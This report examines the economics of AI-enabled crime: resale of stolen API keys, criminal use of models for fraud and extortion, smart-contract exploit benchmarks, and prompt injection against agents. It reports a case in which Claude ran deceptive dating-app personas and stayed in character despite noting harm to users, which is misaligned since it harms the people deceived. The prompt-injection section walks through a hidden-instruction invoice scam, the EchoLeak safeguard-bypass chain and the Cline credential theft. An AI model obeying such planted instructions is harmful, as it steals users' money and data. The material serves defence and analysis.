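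Setting up a transfer station takes little skill. Unit 42 finds that many run on free programs called new-api and one-api, which handle billing, rotate keys and adapt requests to each provider's format. In the cases it investigated, attackers put stolen credentials into a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victims noticed. One attacker in Google's report evaded controls by repeatedly creating accounts in the victim's cloud and soon deleting them. Sugue reports that the attacker also watched the victim's billing page to track the charges.

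Jet Night, the reseller that Google describes most fully, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Duggan says comparable legitimate subscriptions usually cost $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit. Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to bring in $1 million. Google does not estimate how many customers it had. If Jet Night had 1,000 customers, it would have collected $60,000 that month, while each customer ran up an average of $1,000 in charges on the victim's account. A seller who paid the official price for each request could not offer such a plan.

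It is unclear whether the whole bill built up in those eight hours. Duggan gives the two figures side by side as facts about Jet Night, whereas Sugue reports the 500,000 requests separately, as something that happened "in one case". If it did, each request cost about $2. Unit 42 writes that transfer stations can make tens of millions of requests a day, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is closer to one cent each. A coding agent that sends an entire program each time could cost $2 per request, but it seems more likely that the bill built up over a longer period.

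The thief probably earns much less than the victim loses. At silver.inc's discounts, $1 million of stolen use would sell for $400,000 to $600,000, and a flat-rate plan like Jet Night's could bring in far less. The reseller also has to pay for advertising, hosting and perhaps the keys, but doesn't need money mules. According to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. This is plausible while keys are easy to find and models are expensive, but a fall in model prices would make stolen keys less valuable.

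### Resale into China

American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow people in China to use their models, so some customers there buy access from resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. They accept yuan through the ordinary payment apps WeChat and Alipay, and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

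Unit 42 reproduces a Chinese advertisement that offers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or about $5. It believes many customers are developers who want cheap access. Some have other purposes, such as collecting a model's answers to train a rival.

Sellers trade openly, which is a reason to doubt that this market works like the one for stolen bank cards. A seller who takes payment through an app linked to a bank account isn't hiding from the local police. Depending on where he got his model accounts, he may be breaking only an American company's terms of service.

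### Not all cheap access is stolen

Resellers can get access in several ways, and different people bear the cost:

| Type of access | How the reseller gets it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Takes them from a paying customer, or buys them from someone who did | The key's owner, unless the provider cancels the bill |
| Fraudulent sign-ups | Opens accounts under false names to collect free credit, or runs up bills he never pays | The provider |
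| Shared subscriptions | Pays for one flat-rate subscription and divides it among many people | The provider, if the use costs more than the subscription |
| Lawful resale | Buys access under an agreement with the provider | The reseller's customers |

Resale can be lawful, as when Amazon sells Anthropic's models on Bedrock with Anthropic's agreement. Sharing a subscription usually breaks the provider's rules, but no third party gets an unexpected bill. A reseller who paid $200 a month for a subscription could charge ten people $30 each to share it and make $100 a month. Providers set flat prices on the assumption that most subscribers will use far less than the maximum, and ten people sharing one account will use much more than a typical subscriber.

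A single transfer station can pool several of these. Lenhard describes the supply as a combination of stolen keys and accounts that resellers register in bulk. Some methods don't fit neatly into any of the rows. In a case Duggan wrote about in October 2026, attackers connected their own cloud projects to the victims' billing accounts and ran up charges without using a victim's model key.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the market depends on theft. Unit 42 reasons that many resellers use stolen credentials because they can't profit by buying at full price and selling at a discount. Resellers certainly can't profit that way, but free credit and shared subscriptions would also explain a discount. Incident responders mostly see the resellers who steal, because providers that lose money on false accounts don't call them in. Their cases therefore probably overstate theft's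 share of the trade.

Even if companies protected their keys perfectly, resellers could still sell access through false accounts and shared subscriptions. Providers are responsible for stopping both.

### What the buyers risk

Some customers do not know they are using stolen access. Red Sky Alliance reports that certain resellers present it as an ordinary subscription chatbot. A price far below the official one is a warning sign, but as the example of the shared subscription shows, customers cannot tell from the price where the access came from.

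The operator of a transfer station can read every request, so a programmer who uses one may be giving away her employer's unpublished code and any passwords in it. Unit 42 warns that operators may search customers' sessions for sensitive data and use it to attack those customers later. A reseller of stolen keys already knows how to sell credentials, so he could easily earn more by selling any he finds in the requests.

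Operators can also cheat buyers by charging for an expensive model and sending their requests to a cheaper one. Unit 42 lists this as a risk too, though it gives no figures on how often operators do either thing. The riddles that Lenhard's decoys received suggest that people in the trade expect fakes. Such tests would not give an ordinary buyer much protection, because a cheap model can also solve a riddle about counting sheep. Asking a model for its name proves little, since the operator can instruct it to give a false one. The buyer would have to compare many answers to difficult questions with those from the official service, which requires the access she was trying to avoid paying for.

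The most serious danger comes with coding agents, which run the model's commands on the user's computer. A dishonest proxy could add a command that copies the user's files. Lenhard saw visitors try to replace the model on a decoy server with one of their own, and warns that an attacker who controlled the model's answers could use them to take over developers' machines. The visitors' intentions are unknown, and the decoys had no real users to harm.

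Some resellers already have access to their customers' computers. The security firm Symantec reported on a service, aimed at users in mainland China, that reinstalls the genuine coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and changes their settings, presumably so that requests go through the reseller. Duggan relays this from a news summary and treats it as unverified. If the report is accurate, customers who confirm that they have the official program may not think to check where it sends their code.

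## What do criminals earn by using the models themselves?

Some buyers of stolen access want the model to help them commit other crimes. AI companies can see what criminals ask their models to do, so the evidence on how much the models save them is fairly good. The companies rarely see a victim pay, however, so there is only poor evidence on what the criminals earn.

A model can lower costs at almost every stage of a crime. A gang that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it has to find companies with weak security, write to an employee in her own language to get a password, write code to move through the network, and read the stolen files to find out what the company would pay to keep private. Each of these jobs used to need someone with the right skill, but a model can now do much of the work in all of them. Fraudsters gain most from a model's ability to hold thousands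 of conversations at once.

In the profit formula, this lowers both c, the cost of each attempt, and F, the cost of developing the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI cuts attackers' costs and leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged. Similarly, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

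Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample is weak evidence about fraudsters, who often don't need malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and fixing technical problems. Some asked about the staff structure of large companies' finance and personnel departments, which would help them write convincing messages to people who control money or sensitive records.

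### Fraud: thousands of conversations at once

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude operated three-quarters of the profiles. The apps targeted users in the United States and advertised an entirely human service. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 people who had talked to a persona. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and bought coins to get more, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going.

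The other profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They reassured users who had become suspicious by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing live on video. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to choose from.

Without AI, the studio would have needed about 350 people writing one message a minute for eight hours a day to send that many messages. Anthropic doesn't say what the studio paid for the model or what users spent, but the model was probably cheap. If each message took 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation that the model had to process again, the two weeks would have cost about $9,400 at $2 per million tokens, or 38 cents per user. The studio bought access through resellers, so it may have paid less. One user who bought $10 of coins would have covered the cost of the model for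 about 25 others who bought nothing.

The studio also needed no money mules, because its victims paid willingly for what looked like an ordinary app. The fraud was hard to detect from the conversations alone, because the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of a lawful role-play service. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm to users, including some who had disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

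### Extortion: more victims for each criminal

Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it. One, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys left by programmers. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

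These criminals often did not understand the systems they had broken into. They gave an agent a goal, such as finding customer records, and left it to work out where the records were. This saves time because every company arranges its systems differently, and learning a new one used to take a skilled person hours or days.

They sometimes demanded large sums. A separate, Russian-speaking group stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or by offering the data on criminal forums. Anthropic reports no payment in this case, and a demand is much weaker evidence of earnings than a payment. Some companies do pay, and Surnow's *Who Pays* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. These are among the best-known cases,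 so they are weak evidence of the size of a typical ransom, and they don't show how much AI adds to one.

AI's main effect may be to change which companies are worth attacking. Suppose an intrusion costs a gang $20,000 in skilled labour and one victim in ten pays. The gang then loses money on any company that would pay less than $200,000. If agents cut the cost to $1,000, a company that would pay $15,000 becomes a profitable target. Surnow expects small firms to suffer most because they can't afford good security and are unlikely to get early access to the best defensive models.

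This has a limit, because Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and turned it into money. A gang that negotiates each ransom itself may prefer one large victim to 200 small ones. At least one affiliate claimed to have found an easier source of income, rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

### Intrusion: thousands of credentials in under six hours

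Google described its fastest case in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who probably wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for other organisations' passwords and keys, and they dealt with technical problems and switched internet addresses without the attacker's help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

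The attackers took thousands of credentials in less than six hours. ITPro notes that people usually associate this speed and scale with larger, better-funded groups. Nobody has said what the credentials were worth. Many would have needed testing before anyone would buy them, as stolen API keys do.

Google also said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. The six-hour case is consistent with that, since a person first broke in and set up the agents, but it suggests that the human part of such an attack can be short.

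Criminals have also started to use AI to find new flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day attack that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw let an attacker skip the second login step in a popular tool for administering computers. The attacker would still have needed a working username and password, which mass credential theft provides. Google inferred from the code's style that a model had helped, since the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score.

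The criminals planned to use the flaw against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have stopped them before they earned anything from it.

### Pricing an attack with smart contracts

Researchers have tried to measure the profit from an AI attack directly by testing whether agents can exploit smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code, without anyone's approval. A thief who finds a flaw in the code can often withdraw the money at once, so researchers can calculate what the flaw is worth.

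In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test based on 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they made a private copy of the blockchain, the public ledger on which the contract runs. They then gave an agent the contract's code and up to an hour to write a program that would leave the agent with more money than it started with. Ten models, with eight tries each, together stole a simulated $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts.

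The models might have read about some of these robberies during training, so the researchers looked separately at those from after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of them, taking up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

Neither total is a profit, because a real thief doesn't know which contracts have flaws and must also pay to search the ones that don't. To include this cost, Xiao and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 available in the markets where people traded its currency. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Searching every contract with GPT-5 cost $3,476 in API charges, leaving $218.

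An average attempt therefore cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30, and about one attempt in 1,400 succeeded. These figures leave out F. If the researchers had paid a programmer to build the agent, a few hours' wages would have used up the $218. A thief could spread that expense by running the same agent on new contracts every month.

Simulated takings can differ from real ones, as the later history of the two flaws shows. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by the first flaw and returned it to its owners while the researchers were still arranging to do so. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a thief discovered it independently and took about $1,000. A criminal running the same search would have had to get to the money before the hacker and the thief did. The amount also depended on timing. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it but would have been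 worth nearly $19,000 in June.

The test setup also gave each agent a million units of cryptocurrency to trade with, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. Real thieves can borrow money for some attacks of this kind, though not always that much.

Costs have since fallen. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack dropped by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about $1,040, leaving a profit of roughly $2,650. That profit estimate may be too high, because the 70% drop is for successful attacks and most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

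Newer models can also take more from each flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark with 12 robberies reported in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. But these contracts were all already known to have a flaw, so the figure again leaves out the cost of searching for flaws.

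*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reported a very different result two months earlier. It checked a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, on which the best agent had carried out 72% of a selected set of attacks (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). Peng and colleagues suspected that the models had seen many of those flaws in training, so they collected 22 real robberies from after mid-February 2026, when all the models they tested were finished or nearly so. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws in these new cases. But when five agents each attacked all 22 contracts, none of the 110 combinations of agent and contract produced a profitable attack.

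These models were older than Mythos Preview, but the setup probably explains much of the difference. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent the contract's balances and a tool for finding the best way to trade. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up such information and prepare the funds themselves, without hints. A thief who understands cryptocurrency could do this for the agent. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment from the original benchmark in which hints from people raised an agent's success rate from 65% to 96%. A skilled thief with an agent is therefore likely to do much better than the zero in 110 suggests.

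Xiao and colleagues regard their totals as a lower bound on the economic harm that AI attacks could do. That is reasonable for the total, since most valuable software has nothing to do with cryptocurrency, but the profit on each attack could easily be lower elsewhere. Smart contracts have two features that most other targets lack: their code is public, and they hold money that a thief can take directly, with no bank to reverse the payment.

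### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For much of 2026, it was unclear whether any of this had led to more attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The agency thinks attackers are combining freely available attack software with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). ARTEX attracted the most attention. It is the security-testing tool whose agents Amazon's decoy servers recorded in October and early November. Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising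 AI-assisted attacks, but two independent sightings of the same tool make it hard to attribute all of the rise to better recognition.

The security company Bitsight examined criminals' conversations on 16 underground forums between February and August. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its findings, including a tool called MONST3R-AI that a seller offered on one restricted forum. The buyer enters stolen API keys, a spending limit and a list of targets, and an agent then searches the targets for weaknesses at the key owners' expense. The buyer pays almost nothing beyond the price of the keys.

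The seller claimed that the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five per machine. Bitsight could not verify this. Even if the number is right, a finding may be a harmless misconfiguration, and the seller had an obvious reason to count those too.

Talk about AI on the forums grew by 45% over the period, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%. These changes are not good evidence that criminals replaced ransomware and phishing with AI. Bitsight thinks police action and a move to private channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. Forum discussion is also a poor guide to how criminals make money, since they have less to discuss about an established business than a new one.

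Both Anthropic and the NCSC found that the methods were mostly old. The operations in Anthropic's report relied on stolen credentials, devices without the latest security fixes, services left open to the internet, and phishing. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* makes the same point in its title, and Martin quotes the agency as finding that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel". The agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

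There are exceptions, such as the zero-day that Google found. Anthropic also describes a politically motivated hacker who broke into at least four sites using a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Still, most attackers have no reason to pay for new flaws while the old ones work.

Good security practice has become harder to keep up, however. According to Surnow, the average time between the publication of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A company that installs security fixes once a month was reasonably safe in 2018, but by 2026 it could be exposed for weeks after almost every serious flaw is published. Installing fixes promptly now takes more staff or more automation, and many small firms have neither.

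### What criminals gain from the best models

A provider that detects a criminal can refuse his requests or close his account. He may then give up or switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can take away from him. Criminologists call this switch displacement.

Some skilled criminals already seem to be switching to open-weight models. Bitsight found a sharp increase in mentions of such models, including GLM and DeepSeek. Pogorelec reports that members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and that some alter the models to remove their refusals. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most groups below the top level would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models inside clouds it had broken into, which would keep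 the group's requests away from API providers and leave the victim to pay for the hardware.

The dating apps needed only fluent small talk, which open-weight models can produce, so they would have lost little by switching to one. At GLM's official price of $1.12 per million input tokens, the conversations in the earlier estimate would have cost about $5,300. A reseller called CloseRouter advertised GLM for 5.3 cents per million, which would have cut the total to $250. If every closed provider had refused to serve the studio, it could probably have kept operating with slightly less convincing personas.

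Well-defended software is harder to attack. Cheng and colleagues report a test of models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The hardest task was to use a flaw to run the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview did this for 21 of the flaws, and no other model in the standard tests did it for any. A criminal without access to such a model would still need a human expert for this work.

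That advantage doesn't last long. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Keeping criminals off the strongest models therefore delays the hardest attacks but doesn't prevent them. The delay is useful if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit.

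Anthropic found no cybercrime or fraud on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards for the lack of malicious hacking. Another possible reason is that most criminals could get what they wanted from weaker models. But the Russian-speaking gang that had sought up to $2.5 million for stolen data later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated aim of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

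Criminals with stolen keys have a reason to use closed models even when an open one would do. The key's owner pays, the criminal needs no server of his own, and his requests mix with a legitimate customer's. Protecting keys better would remove these advantages and probably push more criminals towards open-weight models. They would then have to pay for their own computing, but providers could no longer see what they were doing. Anthropic, for example, could count the dating apps' personas only because the conversations ran on its model.

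## How can attackers rob people through their AI agents?

An attacker can rob someone through their AI agent by putting instructions where the agent will read them, which is called prompt injection. The agent does the work with the victim's own access to email, files and money, so the attacker doesn't need an account, as he would if he used a model himself.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a command into a website's form and the site's database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate them for a language model.

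### Why an agent follows a stranger's instructions

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train their models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Ignoring all instructions in tool results would not work either, because a user who asks an agent to install a program often wants it to follow the steps on the program's website.

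Suppose Maria runs a bakery, and her agent can read her email and pay suppliers from the business account. Every Friday she asks it to pay the week's invoices. A criminal sends a newsletter about flour prices to her and thousands of other small businesses. At the bottom, the criminal has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, addressed to any assistant that handles invoices. In it, the criminal claims that the flour supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and adds that the owner already knows, so there is no need to mention it.

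On Friday the wrapper fetches the week's mail and adds it to the model's input. Maria can't see the hidden paragraph, but the model receives it as ordinary text. The mail also includes a genuine invoice for $1,800 from her flour supplier. If the attack works, the model returns a structured request to pay $1,800 to the criminal's account, and the wrapper passes it to the payment service. The agent reports that it has paid the supplier. Maria finds out weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money.

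Criminals already send human bookkeepers false notices of changed bank details. A suspicious bookkeeper can call the supplier to check, but Maria had no reason to be suspicious. The same newsletter could also work on every business with a similar agent, so the criminal needs to write it only once.

### Three dangerous ingredients

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, read content a stranger could have written, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An agent that reads private email and strangers' messages but can't send anything might produce a misleading summary, but the attacker would receive nothing.

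It is hard to be sure that an agent can't send data out. When a program loads an image from the web, it sends the image's address to the server hosting the image. If an attacker gets the agent to put a password in that address, the server's owner receives the password. Users can also combine the three ingredients without noticing, by connecting a mailbox one day and a browser the next. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier is responsible for the combination.

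The list is too narrow to cover theft in general. Maria's agent could read strangers' text and make payments, which was enough for the criminal to take her money without seeing any of her private data. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes a later version from researchers at Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". That rule widens the third ingredient to include any power to change things, such as making a payment, and recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of the three.

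### From a hijacked agent to money

Diverting a payment is the most direct way to steal money through an agent, but the attacker then has the problem of cashing out. Cryptocurrency largely avoids this problem, so an agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet is a better target than one that controls a bank account holding the same amount.

Criminals can sell stolen passwords and keys or use them later. In Willison's example, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages to him and then delete them. The attacker can use those messages to take over the owner's other accounts, including ones the agent can't reach. Agents that write software are also attractive targets because programmers' computers often hold API keys and cloud credentials, which resellers already buy.

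Attackers can also use an agent with access to a company's files to steal material for extortion. This takes more work, because they have to judge what the company would pay and then negotiate. But the potential payment is larger, and they need only one successful prompt injection at a suitable company.

### What has actually happened

Most of the known cases are researchers' demonstrations. The best documented is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how a single email could make Copilot leak confidential information without the employee clicking on anything.

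The email had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections, so the researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with confidential documents. The email's instructions made Copilot add an image to its answer, with the confidential text in the image's web address. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's program then tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved addresses, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

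Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the flaw was in a real product, but could mislead readers into thinking somebody lost data.

Researchers have since demonstrated attacks on many other agents. A 2025 entry in Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The firm hid instructions in tiny print in an online guide for programmers. An agent that read the guide collected credentials and code from the user's files, then sent them out by opening a malicious website. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised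 agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, which operates a browser, and another poisoned an agent's memory. A poisoned memory is worse than a poisoned web page in one respect, because the agent may reread the attacker's instruction in every later task.

Criminals have also tried to rob people through their agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites containing hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. This doesn't show that any agent paid.

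The clearest real theft involved Cline, an AI coding tool. AgentWiki, citing Willison, describes how somebody put an injection in the title of a GitHub bug report, which was read by an AI bot that sorted the reports. Through the bot, the attack exposed the credentials Cline's developers used to publish new versions, which led to the release of a malicious version. The bot had all three of Willison's ingredients, since it read strangers' titles, had access to secrets and could run any command. Cline's users had done nothing careless, and many probably did not know the bot existed.

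People can also lose money by installing something malicious themselves. Owners extend personal agents with add-ons, which are packages of tools or written instructions. A malicious add-on gets the agent's access without prompt injection. Criminals also offer fake agents. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs a program called Needle Stealer, which replaces the cryptocurrency wallets in the victim's browser with copies that send the password to the criminals. This is real criminal malware, but it involves no prompt injection, and the criminals could have used a fake game in the same way. Posing as a trading agent probably helps because users expect to give one access to their money.

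### How often injections succeed

Published success rates range from zero to more than half, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and about 99% in a hundred. The reported 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than the single-attempt rate implies.

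Newer models resist these attacks better. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers on this benchmark succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. These figures are from September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

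In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, injections succeeded more often than direct attacks by the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on which of the three versions was tested. Direct attacks on Sol, the version with the highest injection rate, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the attacks were different.

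A fixed collection of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark with fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September results, after the reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. Gray Swan trains an AI attacker on the test scenarios and then lets it make 200 attempts at each one. For browsers, Anthropic used attacks that had been effective against an older model, with ten attempts at each scenario. Fable 5.1's results were:

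| What the agent was doing | Successful attempts, without and with injection safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, against the earlier AI attacker | 9.26%, falling to 2.05% | 31 of 40, falling to 18 |
| Coding, against a stronger AI attacker | 56.87%, falling to 12.80% | 38 of 40, falling to 36 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% in both cases | 2 of 14 in both cases |
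| Using a browser | 2.64%, falling to 0% | 10 of 110, falling to 0 |

The poor coding results came from an older model, Opus 4.8. It answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier, meant to stop criminals from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, flags a request. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier therefore seems to have made honest users more vulnerable. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier may have sent it the requests with the most dangerous-looking injections.

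Anthropic considers the tests harsher than real life, since a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good when a company has built the agent for itself, but weaker when the agent is a product with millions of users. A criminal can subscribe to the same product, create a mailbox like Maria's, and practise on it until an attack works. He can then send that attack to everyone else, and each victim sees only one attempt.

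### What a low success rate means at scale

If 10 million agents read a hidden instruction and it works on 1% of them, the attacker compromises 100,000 agents. Ten million is a realistic number, since more than 10 million people set up accounts for Meta's personal agent within about two months of its launch. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% would still leave 10,000 agents compromised.

The attacker will rarely reach all 10 million. If he can reach 100,000 an hour and the provider blocks the instruction after twelve hours, a 1% success rate gives him 12,000 compromised agents. He may not have enough money mules to cash out most of them, but that would not protect the people whose private data he has already copied.

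The criminal in the earlier invented example spent 1 cent per attempt and made $500 from each success. Ignoring development costs, he breaks even if one attempt in 50,000 (0.002%) succeeds, and loses money below that rate. A success rate of 0.1% is fifty times what he needs, provided that every message reaches an agent able to pay him.

Most of a criminal's messages don't reach an agent that can make payments. Suppose one recipient in a hundred has an agent that reads the mail and can pay without asking, and the attack works on one in a thousand of those agents. The criminal's overall success rate is then 0.001%, and he loses money. If the share of recipients with such agents rises to one in ten, the rate becomes 0.01% and the attack is profitable, even though the model is as secure as before. Developers therefore have to keep improving their models' resistance to keep the attack unprofitable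 as more people give agents access to their money.

### Defences that make the model harder to fool

Developers train models to ignore injections by showing them examples. OpenAI, for instance, built a model called GPT-Red to generate attacks and rewarded it during training for finding ones that work. Training a model to resist injections makes every product that uses it safer. But it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them all, because there are unlimited ways to word an instruction and the model will never have seen most of them.

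A second defence is a classifier that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic's auto mode combines this with another classifier that checks the agent's actions. An injection then has to get past the first classifier and produce an action that the second doesn't flag. With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. His objection holds against an attacker who wants one particular company's files and can keep rewording the message. But a filter that reliably stopped 95% of attempts would make the attack unprofitable for the criminal in the invented example, cutting his average income per attempt from 5 cents to a quarter of a cent, well below his cost of 1 cent. However, he can test his messages against the filter before sending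 them, so most of the messages he sends will get through. Many published defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have proved weaker in adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their methods to suit a particular defence.

Views on how far this approach can go have changed. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing that no existing agent system was secure against these attacks. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Less than a year later, Anthropic was reporting attack success rates of zero for browsers. Defenses have improved, but two months after the first of those results, Gray Swan's stronger attacker could break most of the coding scenarios even with a classifier inspecting the tool results. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts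 had a 57.1% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer with safeguards.

### Defences that limit what a fooled model can do

The other approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and try to make them harmless. In the simplest version, the agent asks the user to confirm important actions. This works well against a payment that the user never requested. But Maria would see a request to pay her usual supplier the correct amount, and would probably approve it unless the screen also warned her that the account number was new. People who have to approve dozens of actions a day also stop reading the requests.

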